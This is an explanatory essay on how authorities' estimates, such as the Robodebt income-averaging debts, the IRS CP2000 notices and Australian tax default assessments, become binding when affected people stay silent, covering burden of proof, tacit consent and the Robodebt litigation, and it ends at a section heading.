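# When a model's estimate becomes binding because the affected person stays silent

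## How silence turns an estimate into a decision

Public authorities often have to decide what a person owes, or is entitled to, without knowing all the facts. They commonly estimate the figure from available records, send the person a notice of it, and let it stand unless the person objects by a deadline. Tax offices and benefit agencies do this on a very large scale. People who build AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as sending messages, buying things or changing files) face a related problem when an agent needs a decision from its principal, the person it acts for, and gets no answer.

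In an invented case, Ruth Keller rents a flat and receives a housing benefit, which is lower for tenants who share their home with another working adult. On 1 May the benefits office writes to her. According to the letter, her son has been living with her for the past year, so she has received £15 a week too much and owes £780. If she disagrees, she has 28 days to reply with evidence. The office receives no reply, and in June it starts deducting the money from her benefit in instalments.

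### From a record to a debt

The case runs through six steps: data, estimate, notice, response window, binding effect, and finally collection or a late correction.

The data here are a copy of the driving licence register, which still lists the son at his mother's address because he never told the licensing authority that he moved out eighteen months ago. The register accurately records the address he last gave, but the benefits office needs to know where he sleeps now.

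The office uses this record to make an estimate, which is a figure or finding about a person inferred from partial data. Its rule is to treat an adult with the tenant's surname and address as living with the tenant, and it then multiplies £15 by 52 weeks. The notice is the message that tells Ruth about the estimate and how to dispute it. The response window is the time she has to reply before the estimate takes effect, which is 28 days in her case. The non-response rate is the share of people who don't reply within that window.

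Ruth is away from late April to mid-June, nursing her father in another city. The objection window closes on 29 May and the estimate becomes binding by silence, meaning it takes legal or practical effect because no valid objection has arrived. If the office accepts objections only in writing, a tenant who phoned to complain also counts as silent.

When Ruth gets home, she finds the first instalment gone and asks her son for a copy of his lease. Whether the lease still helps her depends on finality, the point after which nobody can challenge a decision in the ordinary way. She can get a late correction before that point, but afterwards the office may keep collecting, even if the lease clearly shows that her son lived elsewhere. Either way, Ruth is a wrongful hit, a person whom the estimate flags or charges although the facts do not support it. She has been one since the office ran its address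 check, and the mistake became a debt because she stayed silent.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs a real procedure of this type, with an extra stage in the middle. According to its *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, an automated system compares tax returns with what employers and banks have reported, and an examiner reviews any apparent mismatch. If the examiner confirms the mismatch, the IRS sends the taxpayer a CP2000 notice, which it describes as a proposal, not a bill. The taxpayer has 30 days from the date on the notice to agree or disagree, or 60 if living abroad. A taxpayer who doesn't respond does not yet owe the proposed amount, but the IRS then sends a more formal letter, the Statutory Notice of Deficiency, with a deadline for petitioning the U.S. Tax Court.

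The IRS tells taxpayers who cannot answer the CP2000 in time that they may phone and ask for an extension, but nobody can extend the deadline for a petition, and the court cannot consider a late one. If the taxpayer neither responds to the second letter nor petitions by the due date, the IRS will "assume the proposed changes are correct" and assess the extra tax. The IRS can take eight months or more to compare the records after it receives the returns and reports, so a taxpayer who wants to object may be looking for papers from a year that is well past.

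An estimate like Ruth's needs only a simple formula. The office could have reached the same finding with a statistical model that its staff had trained on thousands of old cases, and the word "model" covers both the formula and machine learning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers a similarly wide range of automated systems, from a program that applies a payment formula in legislation to tools that make predictions. US bank regulators define "model" more narrowly. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

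That exclusion may suit a bank deciding which of its systems need expert review, but it suits the recipient of a letter less well, because a two-line formula can rest on an assumption as wrong as any in a complex model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Automated Decisionmaking in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared annual pay records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, wrongly flagged over 381,000 people. The regulators' guidance warns that even a sound model is risky when people misuse it, and the same is true of formulas. An address match is a good reason to ask Ruth a question, but the office misuses the match by treating it as the answer.

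### Three things the office can take silence to mean

Between 1 May and 29 May, the office learns only that Ruth has not replied. It can interpret her silence in three ways, which lead to different bills: as agreement with the estimate, as a failure to supply proof that the rules require from her, or as evidence that its suspicion is true.

Suppose the office reads silence as agreement. Ruth then owes £780 for the same reason that she would owe it if she had signed a form. There is no penalty, since agreeing to a correction is no offence. But the debt now stands or falls with the agreement, and the philosopher A. John Simmons gives an account of when silence amounts to one. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members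 have consented, Simmons argues, as fully as if they had shouted "aye", provided that five conditions hold:

- They know what is going on and that their consent is in question.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting will not have extremely bad consequences for them.

If any of the first three conditions fails, the silence may only reflect a breakdown in communication. The last two conditions rule out cases such as a chairman asking people to object by cutting off an arm, but nervousness about speaking up is not an excuse. Ruth never saw the letter, so on this account she agreed to nothing. The office would have to write to her again.

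Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, thinks this is too generous. He changes the example so that one board member is daydreaming when the chairman speaks. The chairman was clear and the member was able to listen, so Edward sees no obvious mistake in telling that person afterwards, "you didn't object, so you have to come." He thinks the test is whether people are responsible for the sign they give, whatever they meant by it. He adds that someone can agree in advance, for instance when joining the board, to a rule that later silence will count as consent.

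An authority could say much the same about a claimant who promised on the application form to deal with her post. Not having read the letter would then be no defence. But spending six weeks at a father's bedside is very different from daydreaming, and Edward leaves open the view that some obligations are too serious to arise from consent that nobody intended. The remaining disagreement is about how much attention an office may fairly expect of the people it writes to.

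Another office may not consider whether Ruth agrees, and may instead give her the burden of proof, which means she must produce the evidence and loses if there is none. If she has to show who lives in her home and no lease arrives within 28 days, the office counts the son as resident and she owes £780. Her reasons for not replying may get her more time, but only the lease can clear the debt. If the burden is on the office instead, its only evidence is an entry in a register. If that entry isn't enough proof, Ruth owes nothing, even if she stays silent.

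Tax law often puts this burden on the taxpayer. A default assessment is a tax bill that the authority estimates when a return is missing or not believed. In *Default assessments for overdue lodgments*, the Australian Taxation Office tells anyone who objects to one to give detailed reasons and be able to support them with evidence. The loss may also go beyond the amount in dispute. If the whole benefit depends on proof of the household, Ruth could lose all of it over one missing document, roughly as parents did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

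An office that suspects fraud can also treat Ruth's silence as evidence, reasoning that an honest tenant would have written back. It combines the silence with the register entry and finds that she concealed her son. With a penalty of, say, 50 per cent, she now owes £1,170 and has a fraud marker on her file.

Courts permit a version of this reasoning. Justice Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1923, "Silence is often evidence of the most persuasive character." Priester (2002), an administrative law judge in Iowa, quotes the line in *The Impact of Adverse Inferences in Administrative Hearings* but spends most of the article on its limits. Priester explains that when a party to an administrative hearing refuses to testify, the judge may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the answer would have hurt that party. The judge need not draw this inference, and may not rest the decision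 on it alone. The second limit goes back to *Baxter v. Palmigiano*, a Supreme Court case about prison discipline, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of New York also applies it to civil liability. Priester advises judges to look first at who has the burden of proof, and to hesitate when the penalty is heavy, such as the loss of a livelihood.

The silent people in these cases knew of the proceedings and chose not to speak, and in *Baxter* officials had warned the prisoners that silence could count against them. The benefits office cannot tell whether Ruth opened the envelope, and this difference seems to me to matter more than any of the limits. Her silence is evidence against her only to the extent that tenants who hide a lodger leave letters unanswered more often than other tenants, and the office would have to find out whether they do before relying on it.

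Official letters do not always make clear whether the authority treats silence as agreement or as a failure of proof. The wording of the American tax notice, "assume the proposed changes are correct", could mean either. US debt collection law is clearer. The U.S. Code's *Validation of debts* requires a debt collector to tell a consumer that it will assume the debt is valid unless the consumer disputes it within 30 days of receiving the notice. If the consumer disputes the debt in writing within that time, the collector must stop collection until it has obtained verification and mailed it to the consumer. A consumer who does nothing loses this protection, and the collector can keep asking for the money, but no court may treat the failure to dispute as an admission of liability.

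### Why authorities let silence bind

If an office could act only after getting a reply, anyone who owed money could avoid paying by not replying. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), a comparison of tax authorities, reports that an average of 84 per cent of expected personal income tax returns arrived on time in 2023, across the 36 jurisdictions with figures for every year from 2018 to 2023. Some of the other 16 per cent came in late, and some of the people who missed the deadline presumably owed nothing. But an authority that had to wait for a return before collecting any tax would collect mainly from conscientious people.

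Staff time is the other pressure. The OECD reports that the number of residents per full-time tax employee rose by around 15 per cent between 2014 and 2023. A growing number of authorities now fill in the entire return from data they already hold, and some treat the taxpayer as having agreed after a certain time. Under this system, called auto-assessment, the authority completes the assessment, and it stands if the taxpayer does nothing. This saves work on both sides when the taxpayer is an employee with one job and no deductions. Requiring a positive reply from the millions of people whose figures are right would mostly add signatures without correcting anything.

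Another reasonable argument for letting silence bind is that the affected person has easier access to the facts. Ruth knows where her son lives and can prove it with one document, while the office would have to send an inspector. If most estimates are right and people can correct the wrong ones by post, letting silence bind gives the right result nearly every time and costs very little.

The harm done by wrong estimates depends on whether the people affected are able to object. Suppose the office sends out 10,000 letters like Ruth's, and 1,000 of the estimates are wrong. If all 1,000 people write back, the office corrects their files and each of them has spent an afternoon on it. If 400 of them do not, because they have moved, are ill, cannot follow the letter or no longer have the papers, then those 400 pay money they do not owe, even though 90% of the estimates were correct. The office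 collects £780 from each of them, so it has little financial reason to check its address matches before posting the letters.

How bad this is depends on what a late objection can still achieve. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to scrutinise automated decisions more closely if they could do people serious harm than if they have a short effect and officials can easily reverse them. For the more serious decisions, it also advises agencies to plan in advance how to repair errors. If Ruth can send in the lease in June and get her instalment back, the unanswered letter has caused her some weeks of worry. If the decision is final by then, the lease can't help her and she goes on paying.

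## How the estimate is made: income averaging in Robodebt

Ruth Keller's benefits office used a register of addresses to decide where her son slept. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records in a similar way to estimate the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, took the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight on benefit. Anyone who could not show otherwise got a debt. The program is almost always called Robodebt, though it had at least four official names, according to Services Australia's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

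### A fortnightly test and an annual figure

The main Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what the person earns each fortnight, so someone with irregular work can be entitled to a different amount each time. Justice Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks.

The tax office had no fortnightly figures. Employers gave it one total for the year, sometimes with the dates of employment. Centrelink got from one to the other by division:

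assumed fortnightly income = annual pay ÷ 26

If the employer had given a shorter period of employment, Centrelink divided the income by the number of fortnights in that period instead. The resulting average is right for somebody who earned the same amount every fortnight, but if earnings varied, it may not match any fortnight of the year.

Suppose a man earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, $26,000 in all, and then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights he earns nothing, correctly reports nothing, and receives a benefit. The rules in this example are simplified and are not the real Australian rates: he may earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the "free area"), and each dollar above that reduces his benefit by 50 cents. Averaging then gives:

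- assumed income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- assumed overpayment: ($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425 a fortnight
- assumed debt: $425 × 13 = $5,525

He owes nothing. His employer reported the right total, he reported the right fortnightly income, and the arithmetic is correct, so the whole $5,525 comes from the assumption about when he earned the money.

A woman who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the same year, was on benefit for the second half, and reported no earnings would really have been overpaid $5,525. Her file would show the same information as his, with annual pay of $26,000, 13 fortnights on benefit, and no reported earnings. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by calculating from those records, but a few payslips or a call to the employer would show the difference.

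Averaging also goes wrong for people who are on benefit all year. If someone earns $600 one fortnight and nothing the next, their benefit should be reduced by $225 in the first fortnight and not at all in the second. Averaged, their income is $300 a fortnight, so the reduction is $75 each time, or $150 in total. The total reduction is too low in this example, but the person still loses $75 of benefit in a fortnight without pay.

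Few recipients with jobs earned a steady income. Peter Whiteford analysed government payment data for the later public inquiry and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income across the financial year. The share was around 5 per cent for Newstart, the unemployment benefit, and for Austudy, a payment for older students, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Among those whose income varied, more than 80 per cent sometimes earned over $200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

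The people who received letters were probably even less suited to averaging than recipients in general, because of how Centrelink selected them. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which lawyers for both sides drew up for a test case, sets out the steps in the 2017 version. Centrelink multiplied the person's annual pay by the share of the year spent on benefit, then compared the result with the income the person had reported. For the man in the example, it would have expected $13,000 and found that he had reported zero. An honest recipient with steady pay would have shown no difference and received no letter. Centrelink therefore selected both people who had under-reported their income and honest people whose income was uneven, then calculated what they owed by again assuming even earnings.

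### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of its overview. The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years starting in 2010, and expected a wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it through this one. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.)

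When the computer found a mismatch, Centrelink sent the person a letter or a message through an online government account. Centrelink gave the employer's figure and told the person to confirm or correct it online. Anyone who disagreed with the figure needed old payslips or bank statements. If the person did not reply by the deadline, or replied without details that Centrelink accepted, it averaged their annual pay.

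The agency also averaged the pay of people who logged on and agreed with the figure. Many of them confirmed the employer's name and the annual total because both were right. The agency did not warn them that it would spread the total over the whole period, including months when they had not worked. A person who answered promptly and truthfully could end up with the same debt as someone who never opened the letter.

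The next letter was a debt notice, often with a 10 per cent penalty that the agency called a recovery fee. People still receiving benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before automatic deductions began, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan. If they did not, the agency could send private debt collectors after them, take their tax refunds or threaten to stop them from leaving the country. Computers issued most of the orders to seize money.

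Comparing tax records with reported income was not new. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, date the practice to 2001. The Royal Commission identified five differences between the earlier practice and Robodebt:

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual pay record | A reason to review the file | The main evidence of income, even if neither employer nor recipient had confirmed it |
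| Gathering evidence | An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and could require details from the employer | The recipient had to disprove the figure or face a debt and perhaps a penalty |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic when the agency had no other information that it accepted |
| Staff | Compliance officers handled each case | Most cases were to run online with little or no staff involvement |
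| Period | Reviews each year | Reviews reaching back about five years |

Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. From September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 letters a week. The Royal Commission thought that the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money overpaid in those years, so the remaining files, which nobody had yet checked, were unlikely to reveal large debts.

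### People who never saw the letters, or could not answer them

The agency had good warning that most people would not reply, because about 60 per cent of people in its 2015 pilots did not make contact. The Royal Commission observed, in a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces, that if the full scheme went the same way, 60 per cent of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. In fact, by 27 January 2017 the agency had raised averaged debts against 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people.

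Some of the people who were sent letters had not received benefits for years. The agency wrote to the last postal address it had, or to an online account that former recipients had no reason to check. Others saw the letter but thought their dealings with Centrelink were over, or did not understand what they had to do. The online system sometimes broke down, and people had trouble uploading documents. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

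In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Schneider adds that disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from answering. Centrelink had markers on its files for vulnerable people, who were supposed to get extra help or be kept out of the scheme, but it applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed.

Replying did not help much without the right documents. When the scheme began, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the agency was asking about work from as long as five years earlier. Some employers had closed or would not cooperate. Some people had left a job on bad terms, or did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefit. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that Centrelink often told people who challenged a debt that it would not reconsider without payslips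 or bank statements. Only 1.1 per cent of debts had a formal internal review.

### The Amato case

Deanna Amato worked for a café in Melbourne throughout the 2011–12 financial year, full time until she became a student in February 2012 and casually after that. She received Austudy from April to June. Five years later Centrelink obtained her annual pay figure of $24,811. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, Centrelink divided that figure by 366 days to get $67.79 a day, or $949.05 a fortnight. That was almost four times what she had earned in the fortnights on Austudy.

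On this basis, an officer found that she had been overpaid $2,924.28. That was more than the $2,882.20 Centrelink had paid her for that period, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019). The officer had included a fortnight for which she had not been paid. A penalty of $291.10 brought the bill to $3,215.38.

Amato knew nothing about it. She had moved house in October 2014, and as a former recipient she had no duty to tell Centrelink. In September 2017 Centrelink sent a registered letter to her old address. The post office recorded it as delivered, so the program's rules allowed the case to go ahead if she did not respond within 28 days. A second registered letter came back. In February 2018 officers rang her twice and left messages. An officer applied the averaged income 53 minutes after the second call.

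That September the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. Ten days later she updated her address online, but Centrelink did not resend its earlier letters. She learned of the debt only in January 2019, from her accountant. By then Centrelink had sent eight letters to her old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019).

When she phoned, an officer removed the extra fortnight but left the averaging in place. The department used its legal power to ask her employer and her bank for records only after she sued in June 2019. The employer answered within a week. The records showed that Centrelink had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 in two others. Centrelink waived the $1.48 and returned her money.

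One person's case cannot show how often averaging failed, and a legal aid office naturally picks a strong case to take to court. But the employer answered in a week, which suggests that Centrelink could have obtained better evidence.

### Why averaged income did not prove a debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a benefit payment becomes a debt only if the person was not entitled to it, and Amato's entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight. Her lawyers argued that her annual income was evidence about the wrong period. They also pointed out that Parliament had given officials the power to demand records from employers, and had allowed them to spread income over longer periods only in particular situations, which did not include hers. The Act gave no authority to reverse the burden of proof by using averaged income to make her disprove a debt.

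The government conceded before the hearing, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that the demand for payment was not valid. According to the court's notes, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings. The officer did have Amato's fortnightly reports, which indicated that the earnings were not equal.

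Centrelink knew only that several letters and phone calls had gone unanswered, which was not evidence of what she had earned at a café in May 2012. Parliament can decide that a person who doesn't produce evidence loses, as it has done for taxpayers who dispute an assessment, but it had made no such rule for people on benefits.

The penalty had even less support. Officials could add it if someone had failed to provide information that the law required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information about income. Centrelink wrote "You need to tell us" in its letters, but did not send them as formal demands under the Act. According to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, it still added the penalty to about 72 per cent of debts in the first version of the online scheme because people had not engaged with the scheme. Centrelink therefore treated a missing reply as misconduct, even if nobody lived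 at the address it had written to.

The parties agreed to the Amato orders, so no judge had to decide between competing arguments. The class action named after Katherine Prygodicz, another recipient, extended the result to everyone in the same position. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement with a declaration that a debt was invalid if Centrelink had relied solely on averaged tax-office data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. Averaging could still be lawful for a recipient whose contract or payslips showed steady pay.

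### The officials' case for the scheme

Some recipients had been overpaid, and a government is entitled to recover that money. Officials said everyone had a chance to correct the annual figure before a debt arose. In 2017, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that officials could use averaged income "as a last resort" when someone had not provided better information. In 2018, officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that averaging relied on the best available evidence and that they used it only when the recipient had not taken the chance to respond.

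In April 2017, after investigating the scheme, the Ombudsman concluded that the debts it raised were accurate given the information available and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited his report against critics for more than two years.

The argument that people had a chance to respond relies on the usual reason for treating silence as binding, which is that people have easier access to the facts about themselves. The Royal Commission replied that an opportunity to correct the data did not change what the data could prove. That opportunity had been part of the plan from the beginning, and the 2017 advice cited no legislation or court case to support acting on averaged income when nobody replied. Averaging was also not a last resort in practice, since the department could have asked employers, as it had done for years.

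In late 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that legislation would be needed, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March said that no legislation would be needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

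In 2017 the Department of Social Services first gave the Ombudsman the new legal advice but not the earlier advice. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials provided it but said that the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had since changed the process to address the concerns it raised. The Commission found that this was untrue. The Ombudsman's favourable report is therefore weak evidence that the scheme was sound.

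Meanwhile, the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal had been rejecting averaging, in about 29 decisions up to the end of May 2017 by Justice Murphy's count. The department corrected those individual cases, did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question, and kept averaging for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the draft was never finalised. The government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General gave the same advice.

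### How many people and how much money

The two Federal Court judgments on the class action give the same main figures. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from approximately 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it from about 381,000 of them, so roughly 52,000 people paid nothing. Tech Policy Press gives 381,000 as the number of people Robodebt wrongly flagged, which matches the number who paid.

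Other sources give slightly different amounts. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates the debts at $1.73 billion and the repayments at almost $752 million, and the Royal Commission gives $1.751 billion and $746 million. These are all within about 2 per cent of the judges' figures, and the differences probably come from counting at different dates.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims", a figure that is harder to match to a definition. The class action originally covered about 648,000 people. About 202,000 of them received nothing from the 2021 settlement, largely because Centrelink had calculated their debts from payslips or other information they supplied. A count would exceed 433,000 if it included everyone who received a Robodebt letter, rather than only people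 with averaged debts.

None of these figures is the number of people wrongly flagged, because the government cancelled or refunded debts based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had been overpaid. Some of the 433,000 people, like the woman in the worked example, did owe money. Finding out how many would have required checking their fortnightly pay, which the scheme was designed to avoid.

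SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the $1.763 billion in cancelled debts and the two class-action settlements of $112 million and $548.5 million. If SBS calculated it this way, about $1 billion of the total is money the government claimed but never collected. None of these sums measures the harm to recipients. The Royal Commission heard from people whom the demands had driven to despair, and knew of several who had died by suicide after the government raised debts against them.

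### Findings on officials and the 2026 settlement

In 2021 Justice Murphy thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to explain it as a blunder. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

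The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was Minister for Social Services in 2015 and later prime minister.

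These findings rest on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The new documents also led two class action members to seek to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could claim misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires officials to have known that their conduct was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled before the appeal was heard. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a further payment of up to $548.5 million and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". He thought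 the government's liability for its officials' conduct would not have been difficult to establish, but the misfeasance claim never went to trial.

The settlement includes up to $475 million for compensation, and as much as $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs. A company that helped fund the litigation gets $35 million of the compensation. If the remaining $440 million were split equally among the roughly 125,000 registered claimants, each would receive about $3,500, but actual payments will vary widely.

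People from whom the government collected a debt based on averaged income can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, unless a recalculation showed that they owed at least the amount collected. People excluded by that recalculation, and people who never repaid anything, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

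In September 2026 the government announced legislation to exempt the payouts from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without an exemption, the compensation could count as income and reduce a recipient's benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the money would go out before the end of 2026, but under the estimate before Justice Beach in June, all the fixed payments would be made by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

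People had to respond to another letter to get any of this compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026 to register, after which they would have no right to compensation. The court later accepted forms that arrived by 15 May. Even so, well under a third of the 433,000 people with averaged debts registered, and most of the others will receive nothing from the new settlement, whether they decided not to claim or never saw the notice.

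## Who has to disprove the estimate: tax default assessments

The Robodebt debts were unlawful partly because Parliament had never required people on benefits to disprove an averaged income. It does place a similar burden on Australian taxpayers who receive a default assessment, which is the tax office's own estimate when a return is missing or not believed. To reduce the bill, the taxpayer has to prove both that it is too high and what it should have been.

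### What the Commissioner may estimate

Section 166 of the *Income Tax Assessment Act 1936*, reproduced on AustLII, requires the Commissioner of Taxation, who heads the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), to assess each taxpayer's income from returns and any other information the Commissioner has. Section 167 lets the Commissioner decide the amount on which, in the Commissioner's judgment, a person ought to pay tax. The Commissioner may do this when someone has not filed a return, when a return is unsatisfactory, or when there is reason to believe that a non-filer had taxable income. The amount legally becomes the person's taxable income.

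Gerber's *Default Assessments and Their Contest Before Boards of Review* treats section 167 as a complement to the general duty to assess. He notes that a court will not stop the Commissioner from carrying out that duty unless the taxpayer can show bad faith.

The ATO's *Default assessments for overdue lodgment obligations* lists the sources for an estimate: earlier returns, wages reported by employers, income reported by banks and government bodies, tax statistics, and benchmarks for similar small businesses. Officers may also take the figures from an old return and adjust them by the growth rate of the Australian economy. A café's estimated income could therefore rise even if it has been losing customers since its owner last filed.

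Another method, asset betterment, works backwards from wealth:

estimated income = increase in net assets + living expenses − known receipts that are not taxable

If a couple's net assets grow by $150,000 in a year in which they spend $50,000, and the ATO knows of no gifts or inheritances, it estimates their income at $200,000. A loan from an uncle looks like income unless the ATO knows about the debt and subtracts it from their assets. The ATO used this method on the couple in *Gashi v Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2013). The husband had filed returns for only some of the years in question, and the wife for none.

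Officers must follow an internal practice statement when they make these estimates. According to REB's trade press article *Asset betterment operation obligation and onus*, their decisions must be fair and rest on reasonable grounds, and they must have enough information to form a genuine judgment. REB also reports the complaint that a benchmark is a general statistic that may not reflect the taxpayer's business, and that the ATO can therefore in effect create income that never existed.

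### Why a flaw in the method is not enough

In Australia, a default assessment usually stands even if the taxpayer shows that the ATO used the benchmark for the wrong trade.

The rule goes back to *Trautwein v Federal Commissioner of Taxation*, a 1936 High Court decision. Chief Justice Latham accepted that such an estimate would be partly a guess and almost certainly inaccurate. But he reasoned that if inaccuracy were enough to defeat it, a taxpayer could escape tax by "losing either his memory or his books". So the taxpayer generally has to show what correction would make the assessment right, or at least more nearly right. Latham left open an exception where the Commissioner had no intelligible basis for the figure, even as an approximation. The court could then send the matter back for a new assessment.

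In *Federal Commissioner of Taxation v Dalco* (1990), the High Court explained why a taxpayer who proves that the ATO made a mistake may still lose. The dispute is about whether the assessed amount exceeds what the taxpayer really owes. For example, the ATO might use the wrong benchmark and estimate an income of $90,000 when the taxpayer actually earned $120,000. Cancelling the bill would then reward the taxpayer for the ATO's mistake. If the parties agree to contest a single point, the taxpayer only has to win that point. Otherwise, the Commissioner can rely on any gap in the taxpayer's proof.

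A taxpayer might try to save time by accepting the Australian Taxation Office's figure for sales and arguing only about costs. In *Commissioner of Taxation v Rigoli* (2013), Justice Pagone of the Federal Court of Australia held that such concessions are not evidence. The taxpayer had to prove his "actual taxable income", and agreeing with part of an estimate does not prove that part, because he might have other income that neither figure includes.

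The current Taxation Administration Act similarly requires the taxpayer to prove that the assessment is excessive or otherwise incorrect, and what it should have been. How strictly courts should apply this is less settled. Hanna (2024), in *Default assessments*, identifies a possible split in recent Federal Court decisions on asset betterment. On the "all or nothing" view, a taxpayer who cannot prove the whole figure loses. On the other view, the taxpayer can "chip away" at the assessment. For instance, proving that one large deposit was an inheritance would reduce the assessment by that amount.

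I find the second view easier to defend when the ATO has added up separate items. If everyone now agrees that $80,000 of the supposed income was an inheritance, taxing it does nothing to discourage people from losing their books. The argument is weaker when the ATO has used a benchmark, because there may be no separate item to remove.

### How the bill becomes final

Most individuals have two years from the notice of assessment to object, and some other taxpayers have four. Someone who misses the deadline can ask the ATO to accept a late objection. If the ATO considers an objection and rejects it, the taxpayer has 60 days to go to the Administrative Review Tribunal or the Federal Court. Outside this process, the notice is conclusive evidence that the amount is correct, so if the ATO sues for the debt, the taxpayer cannot defend the case by producing receipts. The ATO can also begin collecting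 before the dispute ends.

Two years is generous compared with Ruth Keller's 28 days, but the dispute itself can take much longer. In *The Counsellor and Commissioner of Taxation* (2024), a counsellor challenged default assessments for the income years ending in June 2014 through June 2017. The Commissioner refused his objection in October 2020, and the tribunal gave its decision in February 2024, almost ten years after the first of those income years ended.

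The Commissioner normally has a limited time to increase an assessment, but there is no limit if there has been fraud or evasion. Azzi (2022) argues that the ordinary objection process does not adequately check whether the Commissioner had reasonable grounds for suspecting either. He thinks only judicial review can do that, because the court then examines how the Commissioner reached the decision. He refers to a major 2014 inquiry that followed "deep concern" among taxpayers and others that the ATO did not always use its powers judiciously.

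A default assessment can also carry a penalty. An older ATO collection policy sets it at 75 per cent of the tax when the required document was not provided, and that is still the basic rate. For someone who filed but understated the tax, the penalty depends on how careless or deliberate the mistake was, and the taxpayer also has to disprove the carelessness or intent. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Laureti v Commissioner of Taxation* (August 2026), the taxpayer had the burden of showing that the shortfall was excessive or did not result from intentional disregard of a tax law. But the Commissioner had not identified precisely which law the taxpayer was supposed to have disregarded, and Justice Perry held that the case was unsuitable for summary judgment (a ruling without a full trial).

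### A tiler who does not file

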